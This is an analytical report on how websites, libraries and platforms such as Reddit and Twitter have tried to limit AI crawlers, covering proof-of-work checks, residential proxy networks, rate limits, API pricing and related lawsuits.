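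Some evidence from other kinds of blocking suggests that the losses can be substantial. A study reported by MediaPost compared large publishers that blocked AI bots with similar ones that didn't, and found that blocking reduced total traffic by 23% and traffic from real consumers by 14%. Perhaps AI products sent fewer readers to publishers whose sites they could no longer crawl. The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because publishers chose whether to block, but the server logs include no comparison group.

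COAR, an association of open-access repositories, also surveyed its field in 2025. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* reports that the survey found countermeasures varied in how well they worked and some kept out legitimate readers and programs. eScholarship, the University of California's repository, planned for this when it tried out Cloudflare by announcing the trial's dates, 13 to 24 July, and giving readers a form for reporting problems. The trial was partly meant to spare readers the CAPTCHAs they had been getting more and more often.

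### How crawlers got into Codeberg

Codeberg, a Berlin organisation that hosts the code of free software projects, relied on Anubis for many months. On 15 August 2025, it announced that AI crawlers seemed to have learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. The site became as slow as if somebody were deliberately flooding it with traffic, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. Codeberg traced some of the bots to networks run by Huawei.

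Codeberg already had a list of address ranges to block, but because of a configuration mistake, it applied the list only to the parts of the site that Anubis didn't protect. The mistake made no difference while Anubis kept the crawlers out. Once Codeberg corrected it, the crawling stopped. Codeberg still praised Anubis for the months of relief.

After proof-of-work failed, an ordinary blocklist ended the crawl because the crawlers came from data centres with known addresses. It wouldn't have helped against the traffic that a website operator called Symbiote described, in which over 500,000 addresses from all kinds of internet providers sent about two requests each.

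The Linux kernel's site had a similar experience over a longer period. The puzzle difficulty was 4 when Ryabitsev-Prime announced the switch to Anubis in spring 2025, but by summer 2026 bots were solving puzzles at difficulty 5. Ryabitsev-Prime joked that at difficulty 6 a hijacked television might catch fire. Others replied that the hijacked device probably only relays traffic while a server elsewhere solves the puzzles.

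By 2026, some operators were adding tarpits, which feed crawlers endless pages of nonsense, or considering them as a replacement for Anubis.

### Why the logs and the models can both be right

The economic models estimate whether a puzzle can make crawling unprofitable for an operator who solves it at the lowest possible cost. The logs mostly record crawlers that didn't solve the puzzle, which fits Iaso's view that most of them can't run the script. A crawler that can't run the script fails at any difficulty, so its failure doesn't show whether its operator would have paid for the computation.

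The best evidence for this explanation comes from Glade Art, which tried Anubis at difficulty 1 on a tarpit that was getting several hundred thousand requests a day. A puzzle at that level takes 16 tries on average, and the free machine in Ormandy's test could make them in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. So little computing can't have deterred anyone, yet over the next 24 hours the tarpit got about 11 requests, most of them from curious people. This was only one test, though, and a tarpit attracts crawlers that follow links indiscriminately, and these may be simpler than most.

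Many crawlers also did not use an even easier way in, which was to not claim to be a browser. A participant in the discussion of Glade Art's article showed that in March 2026 the Linux kernel's site still let in a simple download tool that made no such claim. On the Halo site, only about 20,000 of some 609,000 requests seem to have got in this way.

If Anubis mainly filters out crawlers that don't run scripts, its protection should end fairly suddenly when a crawler's operator adapts, as it did at Codeberg. Raising the difficulty should then do little, because the crawler can already solve the challenges and computing is cheap.

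How long the protection lasts depends on whether a solver is worth writing. Brucker (2025) reported good results with Anubis that November in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough websites used it. One solver works on all of those sites, so each new site makes it more valuable. A small site with its own unusual check might stay protected for longer, even if the check were easier to pass.

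Puzzle difficulty could still matter for crawlers that run a full browser. If such a crawler gives each page five seconds to load, a puzzle that takes ten seconds would stop it until its operator raised the time limit, even though the computing costs almost nothing. That might be why a higher difficulty sometimes works for a while.

An operator could test whether crawlers are put off by running a script or by the work and waiting that a puzzle adds, keeping everything else the same. The server would assign each new client at random to one of five groups: no challenge, a script without a puzzle, or a puzzle at difficulty 1, 4 or 5. If running the script matters, nearly all of the fall in traffic will appear between the first two groups. If the work or the waiting matters, traffic will keep falling as the puzzles get harder. The group with no challenge would have to be small, perhaps 1% of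 clients, because a crawler with thousands of addresses would get some of them into it and could use those to copy the site.

The operator should also record how long each solution takes. A cluster at around one millisecond would reveal purpose-built solvers, which an average like Tumbleson's can hide.

The operator could use the same trial to estimate how many readers the puzzle turns away, by tracking visitors who are almost certainly people, such as those following a personal link in an email from the library. If 98% of them reached the page without a challenge and 90% did at difficulty 5, the puzzle would be turning away about one reader in 12, even if none of them complained.

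## Residential proxies and limits counted by IP address

On 2 December 2024, staff at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill noticed that the library's online catalogue kept shutting people out. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) reports that the logs showed 500 or more searches at once, compared with about 100 during normal heavy use. Thousands of searches a minute were coming from customers of AT&T, Spectrum and Verizon across the United States, and each one looked like an ordinary search.

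*Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library tried one defence after another. It first limited each IP address to 80 requests in five minutes, and later to 60. Each time, the site recovered briefly before new, slightly slower bots arrived. Most made about 10 requests a minute for three to five minutes, a total of 50 at most.

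A much stricter limit wouldn't have helped either. In the week to 4 December, the catalogue received 3.6 million requests from 207,351 addresses, an average of 17 each. If the requests were evenly spread, halving the load would have meant allowing each address fewer than nine requests a week, which a student could use up in one sitting.

The library did better by looking at what the bots asked for. Its catalogue lets people narrow a search with filters, such as language or place of publication. A person might apply half a dozen, but on 4 December the catalogue received 140,104 requests with 15 or more. The library began banning addresses that used too many filters, setting the threshold between 8 and 12 depending on the traffic. Requests fell by 81% in a week, although the number of addresses rose slightly, to 220,110. Each new address could still make a search or two before the library banned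 it.

After nearly a month, the crawlers began using fewer search filters and more IP addresses. The library banned blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses and then all of China, and the traffic moved to Brazil. A commercial firewall that rated how trustworthy each client seemed also worked for about a month. Finally, the library installed Turnstile, a free Cloudflare tool that checks a visitor's browser and behaviour, usually without the visitor doing anything. The load returned to normal within hours, and restoring the ban on heavily filtered searches ended the few remaining outages.

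These last two defences seem to have caused real users little trouble. The library challenges only filtered searches, at most once a day for each client, and exempts people on campus. It heard of two people with problems in Turnstile's first four months, and of one person in five months with the filter rule, though some others probably left without complaining. The country bans were harsher because they shut out every reader in China and then Brazil. At least seven staff members spent most of a week on the first response alone.

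Casden and colleagues suspected a residential proxy network because identical requests arrived at the same moment from unrelated addresses. They couldn't establish who was behind it.

### How a home connection joins a proxy network

A residential proxy company rents out other people's internet connections. According to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026), most such services route a customer's request through their own network to a device in somebody's home, which fetches the page and sends it back the same way. The only IP address visible to the website is the home's.

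Include Security's *The Smart TV in Your Living Room Is a Node* (2026) examines the software that does this for Bright Data, one of the largest providers. An independent researcher took apart the iPhone version and recorded its traffic for 30 days. The software keeps a connection open to Bright Data's servers and reports the phone's battery level, network and processor load. If these are within set limits, the servers can have the phone fetch web pages. The phone counts as idle even if its owner is reading the screen or making a call.

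The default settings allow 200 gigabytes a month over Wi-Fi. At 100 kilobytes a page, that is two million pages, more than PatronView's entire site. The settings also contain a cap of 500 megabytes a month for most countries, and Include Security doesn't explain how the two limits interact. The lower one may be for mobile data.

Devices join these networks in three main ways:

- **Apps:** Proxy companies pay developers to include their software. Sutter (2026), in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*, reports that Spur, a firm that tracks proxies, found it in 2,058 of 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions. A Pac-Man game let players choose between watching advertisements and sharing their connection. The consent screens that Sutter examined appear once, and the proxy can keep running after the viewer closes the app.
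- **Payment to the owner:** Some apps reward people directly for sharing bandwidth. In a survey described by Corrons and Rubín (2026), in *Your IP, Their Traffic*, 17.2% of US consumers said they used one, but only 8.8% could correctly identify how residential proxies work.
- **Malware:** Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the people behind Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices, had turned from flooding websites to renting the devices to proxy services. They can also earn commissions by installing a proxy company's software on devices they have hijacked, so a consent screen doesn't prove that the owner agreed.

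A rotating proxy service sends a customer's requests through a succession of homes, so a website may never count more than one or two from any one address. With a fixed address, all the requests count towards the same total, and an ordinary rate limit can work. Some fixed addresses that look residential aren't in homes. Spur says that sellers trick internet providers into routing large numbers of addresses to them and then resell these as data-centre proxies.

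### Counting the addresses

In *Resident Evil* (2019), the first large academic study of residential proxies, Mi and co-authors sent requests through several proxy services to their own web servers and recorded the IP address each request came from. They found about six million addresses, many of which seemed to belong to hijacked devices.

*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) applied the same idea to two services. Its 58 million probes found 2.12 million addresses, of which only 12% appeared in earlier collections from 2017, 2019 and 2021. A blocklist based on those collections would have missed the other 88%, because internet providers often give homes new addresses and each service recruits different devices.

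Commercial trackers report far larger numbers. In October 2025, Spur's co-founder told Krebs on Security that the firm had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Among individual networks, Spur ranked Luminati, Bright Data's former name, first with 11.9 million addresses, NetNut second with 11.0 million and Oxylabs fourth with 6.8 million. Three other names in the top ten belong to the Chinese company IPIDEA. Together they had 14.1 million addresses, which would make IPIDEA the largest if the three don't overlap.

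Bright Data called Spur's estimates dramatically overstated and suggested that others were passing off addresses as Bright Data's. Oxylabs said its pool had grown much more slowly than Spur's numbers implied. Both companies said they knew of no tenfold or hundredfold growth. They were probably responding to earlier figures that wrongly included fixed addresses, an error by Spur that Krebs on Security corrected on 1 November. Bright Data's objection seems inconsistent with its advertising, which by October 2026 offered over 400 million residential addresses, according to Dupple's *Bright Data pricing in October 2026* (2026). The company may be counting every address that has ever been available.

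Counts of devices are lower than counts of addresses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices, compared with Spur's figure of 11 million addresses several months earlier. One device can use several addresses over time, and a limit counted by address gives it a new allowance for each address.

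Corrons and Rubín, who work for the antivirus company Gen, looked for proxy software on the Windows computers it protects. In September 2026, they found Bright Data's software on about 1.47 million of them, and software from any provider on about 56,000 in the United States. By contrast, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group. Gen's count is a minimum because it leaves out phones, televisions, routers and computers protected by other companies' antivirus software. Its advantage is that Gen identified the software on every computer it counted.

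### What another address costs

Suppose a site allows each address 60 requests an hour. A crawler with 10,000 addresses can then make 600,000 requests an hour, enough to copy a site of 1.5 million pages in two and a half hours. If the site cuts the limit to 6 an hour, the crawler needs 100,000 addresses to maintain the same speed, which is still a small fraction of a large proxy network.

The crawler's bill stays the same, because residential proxy companies generally charge for data rather than addresses. The provider Proxidize advertises prices from $1 a gigabyte and doesn't ask web scrapers for proof of identity. Bright Data's list price in October 2026 was $8 a gigabyte, or $4 during a promotion. At the low end, TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* reports that a seller of hijacked connections charged 30 cents a gigabyte.

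Bright Data charges for data in both requests and responses, including headers, according to its AWS listing. If each page takes 100 kilobytes in total, a thousand pages use 0.1 gigabytes and cost 10 cents at Proxidize's lowest price. The table compares this with the cost of solving an Anubis puzzle for every page, assuming a machine costs a dollar a day, as estimated earlier.

| What the crawler pays for | 1,000 pages | 1.5 million pages |
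|---|---|---|
| Proxy at $0.30 a gigabyte | 3 cents | $45 |
| Proxy at $1 a gigabyte | 10 cents | $150 |
| Proxy at $4 a gigabyte | 40 cents | $600 |
| Proxy at $8 a gigabyte | 80 cents | $1,200 |
| Puzzle at difficulty 4 | 0.04 cents | $0.54 |
| Puzzle at difficulty 6 | 9 cents | $140 |

Even the $1 proxy costs nearly 300 times as much as the default puzzle. Forcing crawlers to use residential proxies therefore costs them much more than setting them easy puzzles, and the site's readers don't have to wait. A hundredth of a cent per page won't deter a company that wants the text for training AI models, but it might deter someone who fetches the same pages thousands of times a day, as the crawlers in North Carolina did.

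The cost depends heavily on page size. If a site's checks force the crawler to run a browser that loads every image and script, a page might take 2 megabytes, and a thousand pages would cost $2. This somewhat supports Iaso's argument that making crawlers run a browser matters more than the puzzle, although a crawler can set its browser to skip the images.

Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* (2026) cites a survey in which the median price of residential proxies for customers buying 5 gigabytes fell by 53% in a year, to about $4 a gigabyte.

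### Who else is behind a blocked address

If a site can't limit these addresses effectively, it can block them, but each household with a proxy also uses its address for its own traffic. Many of these people don't know that a device in their home is relaying traffic for others. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that their own traffic can be flagged as suspicious, or blocked by their internet providers. According to Krebs on Security, Spur's co-founder said this kind of scraping is so hard to stop because blocking it risks blocking real people.

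A single IP address can serve a family, a dormitory or many customers of a mobile operator. If 100 people share an address that a site limits to 60 requests an hour, each person gets one request every 100 minutes on average. Raising the limit for widely shared addresses would help these people, but proxy customers who reach the site through those addresses would get the higher limit too.

Banning whole blocks of neighbouring addresses multiplies the damage. The North Carolina library's filter rule banned 16,000 addresses in its first 48 hours. If each had been in a different block of 256, banning the blocks would have shut out 4.1 million addresses. The real number would have been smaller, since the library started banning blocks when it saw many neighbouring addresses, which can share a block.

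Long bans are also riskier for home addresses than for data centre addresses. The library's automatic bans on known AI crawlers start at a day and reach a year for repeat offenders, which is reasonable when a cloud company keeps the same addresses. But a home's address may pass within days to another customer, who would then be blocked. A challenge such as Turnstile does less harm, because someone who inherits a bad address usually loses only a few seconds.

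### Shutting down the supply

Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) reports that on 28 January 2026 Google acted to take offline the domains of IPIDEA, a residential proxy network. Dubois, in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers*, cites a newspaper's estimate that the network would lose over nine million devices. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google had seen more than 550 groups of hackers and spies use the network in one week that month.

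IPIDEA's customers could switch to other proxy networks. The founder of Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, says in Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) that NetNut became much more popular after the action against IPIDEA. IPIDEA also started reselling connections from other networks. In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, whose owner had disputed that it was a botnet, and Google disabled apps that contained its software. Google says NetNut lost millions of devices as a result, but warns that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors.

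These device counts don't show whether websites received less crawler traffic. Nearly three months after the seizure, Corrons and Rubín still found NetNut's software on about 474,000 Windows computers, although it may no longer have had a working network to join. Prices are a rough check, because a serious shortage of proxies should have raised them. Bright Data's half-price offer in October doesn't suggest a shortage, though one company's promotion is weak evidence.

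Television makers can block proxy software before a device joins a proxy network. LG told Krebs on Security that it would suspend apps that kept the software (*LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps*, 2026). In August, Samsung began rejecting new apps that contained it and removing old ones, according to Keverenge's *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps* (2026). Amazon already had such a rule. Households can also block the servers that Bright Data's software connects to, which Include Security lists, but people who don't know about the software are unlikely to do so.

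Some proposals go further. Google wants to act against several connected providers at once, and asks internet providers and app platforms to share information and block the servers that control hijacked devices. Sutter wants device owners to have continuing control over the proxy and platforms to supervise it, rather than relying on a single consent screen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), written after a roundtable on the IPIDEA action, urges policymakers to take up the problem.

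### The case for lawful uses

Businesses use residential proxies to compare prices, check that their advertisements appear correctly and collect public data. A shop that suspects a competitor of showing different prices in different cities needs to see the competitor's site as local customers in each city see it. Oxylabs, one of the companies Reddit has sued over scraping, argues that nobody should claim ownership of public data that isn't theirs.

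Bright Data and Oxylabs also say they vet their customers. Spur agrees that both are stricter than most of the industry, requiring video calls and forbidding resale. Bright Data says that everyone in its network has opted in. Sutter found that Bright Data's television software blocks access to other devices in the home, while samples from two other suppliers, one of them linked to Oxylabs, had no comparable block.

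*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes Google's view that bad actors overwhelmingly dominate the use of these networks, and reports a corporate security chief's opinion that the lawful uses don't justify the harm. Google's counts of hacking groups show that many criminals use the networks, but not what share of the traffic is criminal.

The distinction matters less for an overloaded website, because proxy companies mostly regard web scraping as a legitimate use, so a scraper can pass their checks and still overwhelm a library's website. Vetting could help if providers also limited the combined rate at which their customers send requests to any one site. A provider can count requests by customer, which the site can't do, but someone could still get around the limit by buying from several providers.

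### Perplexity and undeclared crawling

A crawler can hide its identity without residential proxies. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025), Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of repeatedly changing its User-Agent, IP addresses and networks to access sites that had disallowed it. Cloudflare had set up new websites that disallowed all crawlers, and found that Perplexity could still answer detailed questions about them.

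Perplexity replied that its agents fetch pages only when a user asks for something, and only the pages needed to answer. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. According to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and introduced measures to block the crawling.

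The two parts of the reply address different accusations. If the requests came from BrowserBase's other customers, Cloudflare overestimated Perplexity's traffic, but that wouldn't explain how Perplexity knew what was on the test sites. The argument about users might explain it, since Cloudflare's staff had asked Perplexity about those sites. Whether a site's ban on crawlers should also cover a page fetched for one person is a policy question that can't be settled with traffic logs.

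The disagreement over BrowserBase also involves a shared address. Many companies' agents can reach a site through the same cloud browser service, so a site that blocked the service to keep out one company's agents would block the others too.

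## Reddit's and Twitter's 2023 charges and read limits, before and after

In 2023, Twitter and Reddit began charging for APIs that developers had used for free. Twitter also limited how many posts a person could read in a day. Like libraries, the two companies can't see who is behind a residential proxy, but they have data that AI companies will pay for.

### Twitter's API

Until early 2023, anyone could register for Twitter's API and use it for free, within limits. Approved academics could download 10 million tweets a month. On 2 February 2023, about three months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end within a week. It then postponed the change and published new plans at the end of March.

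Musk justified charging for Twitter's API by writing that free access made it easy to set up 100,000 bots. He wrote that a charge of about $100 a month with an identity check would largely stop this.

Twitter's new free plan let developers post tweets but was almost useless for reading them. Developers could read 10,000 tweets a month for $100 or, from May, a million for $5,000. Large customers paid a reported $42,000 a month for 50 million, and an academic who had been downloading 10 million a month now needed that plan. The price of 1,000 tweets was therefore $10 on the cheapest paid plan and 84 cents on the largest. Such volume discounts are normal in business, but a throttle on bulk collection would charge the heaviest users at least as much per tweet as other users.

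Twitter, by then called X, doubled the price of the cheapest plan to $200 in October 2024. A year later it began testing a charge for each use of the API in place of monthly plans.

### The daily limits on reading

On 30 June 2023, Twitter stopped showing tweets to people who weren't logged in. The next day, Musk announced a daily limit on how many posts each account could read, and raised it twice within hours.

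| Type of account | First limit | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Unverified | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| New and unverified | 300 | 400 | 500 |

Someone with an ordinary account who spent three seconds on each post would have reached the first limit in half an hour. Many people reached it, and Twitter stopped working for them.

Musk blamed extreme levels of data scraping and said several hundred organisations were doing it. TechTarget's *Reddit pricing* reports that the company said it was trying to keep out bots and other bad actors. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, doubted that scraping, which had gone on for years, had suddenly become bad enough to need such measures.

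A web developer, Sheldon Chang, showed that Twitter's website repeatedly sent the same requests when it couldn't load tweets. This loop could explain some of the load on 1 July, but it seems to have resulted from the new restrictions, so it doesn't explain why Twitter had closed the site to logged-out visitors the day before. Others attributed the restrictions to Twitter's contract with Google's cloud service, which was due for renewal on 30 June after a dispute over unpaid bills, although Twitter had reportedly started paying again by then. Twitter never published traffic figures that would settle the cause. Within days, people without accounts could again open links to single tweets.

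Whatever their purpose, the limits were an odd way to stop scrapers. A verified account cost $8 a month and could read 10,000 posts a day, or 300,000 a month, so 167 such accounts could read 50 million posts a month for about $1,300. The API charged $42,000 for the same number. A scraper using free accounts would have needed about 1,700. Twitter could raise the cost by banning accounts that read their full quota every day, but scraping would have cost as much as the API only if Twitter banned each verified account within about a day. The login rule probably did more against scrapers than the limits, because it let Twitter count reads by account instead of by IP address.

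### Reddit's price and Apollo's bill

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would start charging for its API. From 1 July, the price was 24 cents per 1,000 calls. TechTarget reports that an app could still make up to 100 calls a minute without paying, or 10 if it didn't identify itself through OAuth, a standard method of logging in.

From 1 July, Reddit also applied its rate limit to all of an app's calls combined. Previously, each combination of app and user had its own limit, so an app with more users could make more calls.

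That forced Apollo, an app that many people preferred to Reddit's own, to shut down. According to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Would Need to Pay $20 Million Per Year*, Apollo had made 7 billion calls in the previous month, and its average user made 344 a day. That is about one call every four minutes, far fewer than a crawler would make. But the figures imply around 680,000 users, who together made about 160,000 calls a minute, or 1,600 times the free allowance.

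Reddit quoted Christian Selig, Apollo's only developer, $12,000 for 50 million calls. At Apollo's seven billion calls a month, that would have come to $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year. Each user would have cost Selig about $2.50 a month. Imgur, an image-hosting site, charged Apollo $166 for the same number of calls, 50 million.

Many people compared Reddit's price of $12,000 for 50 million requests with Twitter's price of $42,000, which NBC Philadelphia describes as being for 50 million requests and MacRumors as being for 50 million tweets. Twitter's plans counted tweets, and one request can return up to 100 of them, so a request that returned 100 tweets cost about 8 cents, compared with a fortieth of a cent for a Reddit request.

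In emails that Selig later published, he and Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, discussed whether Apollo could survive (Selig and Huffman, 2023). Selig offered to drop most of the free users, which would have cut Apollo's calls by 86%, and asked for half the price and three months to adjust. A Reddit employee answered that Reddit offered no negotiated discounts and that the first bill wouldn't be due until the end of August.

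Selig wrote that Apollo would not survive the full price even without its free users, but the figures don't clearly support this. The remaining 980 million calls would have cost $235,000 a month. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* puts Apollo's paying subscribers at about 50,000, so the calls would have cost $4.70 per subscriber. With Apple taking 30%, Selig would have had to charge about $6.70 a month instead of $1.50. Narwhal, a similar app, stayed open and planned to charge between $4 and $7.

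The short notice did more damage because some users had already paid $10 for a year of Apollo, which brought in 58 cents a month after Apple's share. Even at 100 calls a day, a level Selig thought unachievable, each of these subscribers would have cost Apollo 72 cents a month until the subscription ran out. Apollo and Reddit Is Fun closed at the end of June. BaconReader, Boost and Sync also shut down.

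### What the price was for

Huffman's public reason for the charges in April was AI. He told the New York Times that Reddit's posts were valuable and that Reddit didn't need to give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. By June, his reason was the cost of supporting other people's apps. *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (Grantham-Philips, 2023) reports his estimate that these apps cost Reddit about $10 million a year in infrastructure, half of what Apollo alone would have been charged.

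Huffman elsewhere put the cost at tens of millions, which would be closer to the price. But in his emails, Selig recalled Reddit explaining the price by opportunity cost, meaning what Reddit could have earned from the same users. Platformer points out that apps like Apollo didn't carry Reddit's advertisements. A user who moved to the official app would start to earn Reddit money, and Reddit was preparing to go public. By this account, the apps' closures were worth more to Reddit than their fees would have been, although Huffman denied that Reddit was trying to kill the apps.

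### The protest and the 98%

On 12 June 2023, the volunteers who moderate Reddit's forums began to close them in protest at the new charges. Nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000 active forums closed that week, and over 4,000 were still closed that Friday. The site crashed for a while on the first day. Reddit didn't change the price, and it told moderators that it would replace those who kept large forums closed.

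Reddit let moderation bots continue for free, along with noncommercial apps for people with disabilities, such as RedReader and Dystopia. Platformer said it was telling that Reddit hadn't considered blind users before announcing the charge.

Reddit also said that 98% of apps would keep free access, as long as they didn't make money and stayed under the limit. An earlier post by Huffman said 90%. Even if accurate, these figures are poor measures of the effect, because they count a small personal script the same as a popular app like Apollo. Reddit didn't publish the share of users or API calls that the free apps accounted for.

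Reddit said that moderators carried out 93% of their actions through its website or its own apps. The other 7% were done with outside tools, and may have been concentrated among moderators of the largest forums, who have the most spam to remove. In Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), the Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert says that many moderators also relied on archives of old posts, which the exemption for moderation tools didn't cover.

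### Researchers

Pushshift was the main archive of this kind. It copied Reddit's posts as they appeared and let researchers and moderators search them. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later restored the service for moderators only. Reddit said that academic use of its API would remain free. But a researcher who starts collecting today can't get posts that users have since deleted, and 100 calls a minute is slow for a study of a whole forum's history.

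The evidence on Twitter is a little better. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers in 2023 and found that over 100 studies of the platform had been cancelled, suspended or changed, according to Reuters. As with the GLAM-E Lab's survey, the researchers affected were probably the most likely to answer, but a hundred disrupted studies is still a lot. Many also said they feared being sued by the company, so the price wasn't the only reason.

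A university group usually can't avoid a charge by buying 167 accounts or renting a proxy network, because it needs its ethics board's approval and has to explain in its publications how it got its data.

### AI companies

The price of Reddit's API could not have deterred an AI company. Reddit holds billions of posts and comments, and one call can fetch up to 100 of them. If there are 10 billion and every call returns 100, a complete copy would take 100 million calls and cost $24,000, which Apollo would have owed after about ten hours of use.

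A company that didn't want to pay could also have split its calls among several apps, each using the free allowance. At 100 calls a minute, one app can make 144,000 calls a day, so 23 apps could make the 100 million in a month. This would have broken Reddit's rules. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* explains that commercial use of Reddit's content requires a licence, whatever the number of calls, so AI companies had to pay for one even if their calls were free.

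Google signed a data contract with Reddit in early 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, which would buy 250 billion calls at the API's list price. OpenAI signed one in May 2024 on undisclosed terms. Before its share sale in March 2024, Reddit told investors it had data contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years.

These sums are much larger than anything an app developer could pay, though still small compared with Reddit's advertising revenue. PPC Land reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Reddit earned $549 million from advertising and $36 million from everything else, including the licences. Advertising revenue had grown by 74% in a year and other revenue by only 7%, so Reddit probably hadn't signed another contract as large as Google's in that time.

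### The suit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in a San Francisco court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had tried to access Reddit more than 100,000 times since July 2024 (Ghaffary, 2025, *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data*). It also accused Anthropic of evading Reddit's limits on IP addresses and ignoring the site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch. Anthropic disputes the claims.

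A hundred thousand requests over eleven months is about 300 a day. A single app could have made them all within Reddit's free allowance in 17 hours. If the figure is nearly complete, Anthropic would never have hit a rate limit loose enough for ordinary apps. Most of Reddit's complaint concerns permission, such as whether Anthropic broke the user agreement and kept posts that users had deleted, though it also includes a claim for interference with Reddit's servers.

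Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. That would help Anthropic, because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Thompson wrote in her order that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was only deciding which court should hear the case, and Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer the allegations.

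Anthropic then repeated the copyright argument in the state court. At a hearing on 12 August 2026, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about its users' privacy but didn't indicate how they would rule (Miller, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*).

### The suit over Google's search results

In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that supply scraped data or proxies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025), Reddit alleges that the three companies took Reddit posts from Google's search results, where Google shows excerpts under its licence, and that Perplexity bought the data from at least one of them.

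None of this touches Reddit's API or website, so Reddit could not detect it by counting requests. The barrier was SearchGuard, Google's system that uses CAPTCHAs and browser tests to keep programs out of its search results. Reddit relies on a US law against bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Perplexity replied that the law doesn't punish a company for merely buying data, and mocked how many steps separated it from the alleged wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)). Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) objects to the suit on behalf of everyone else who uses programs to read the web.

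At the end of July 2026, a federal judge in New York let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can read. The judge compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and opens only for them. The ruling assumes that Reddit's allegations are true, and Reddit still has to prove them.

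If it stands, a weak check could be more useful to a site than the tests of Anubis and CAPTCHAs suggest, because a company that can be sued may decide not to bypass the check. This wouldn't help against crawlers whose owners nobody can identify. It also doesn't help every site with a check. Another federal court dismissed Google's own claims against SerpApi because Google hadn't given enough detail about its licences.

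The judges in the two Reddit cases also disagreed. The New York judge threw out the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were copyright claims in substance, but Judge Thompson had found that the same two kinds of claim against Anthropic were not.

### Did the price work?

The Next Web's *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%* compares Reddit favourably with publishers such as the New York Times, which spend money trying to keep AI companies out while Reddit sells them access. This view has some merit, because Reddit could hardly have sold Google a licence for data it was giving away. Ending free access was therefore probably necessary for the contracts, even if the 24-cent charge had nothing to do with what Google paid.

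On the other view, the price failed because AI companies could take the same posts from web pages and search results. The main evidence is Reddit's lawsuits. The New York judge accepted, at least for now, that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence. It's less clear that the price made companies switch from the API to scraping. AI companies had trained models on web pages for years before 2023, and some may never have used the API.

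The second view seems closer to the truth if the price is judged as a throttle. The companies that signed contracts got more access than before, and those that didn't are accused of continuing without them. The people whose use fell were those who depended on an app or archive with a known owner and a small budget. The change did well as a source of revenue, but Reddit might have got the same contracts while charging Apollo half as much.

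Neither Reddit nor Twitter has published how many automated requests it received before and after the 2023 changes, which would be the obvious way to check whether they reduced scraping. Other events also make the effect hard to isolate. Musk had dismissed much of Twitter's staff, and advertisers were leaving. Reddit wanted to look profitable before its share sale. Demand for text was rising throughout because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so scraping could have grown after the charges even if they prevented some of it.

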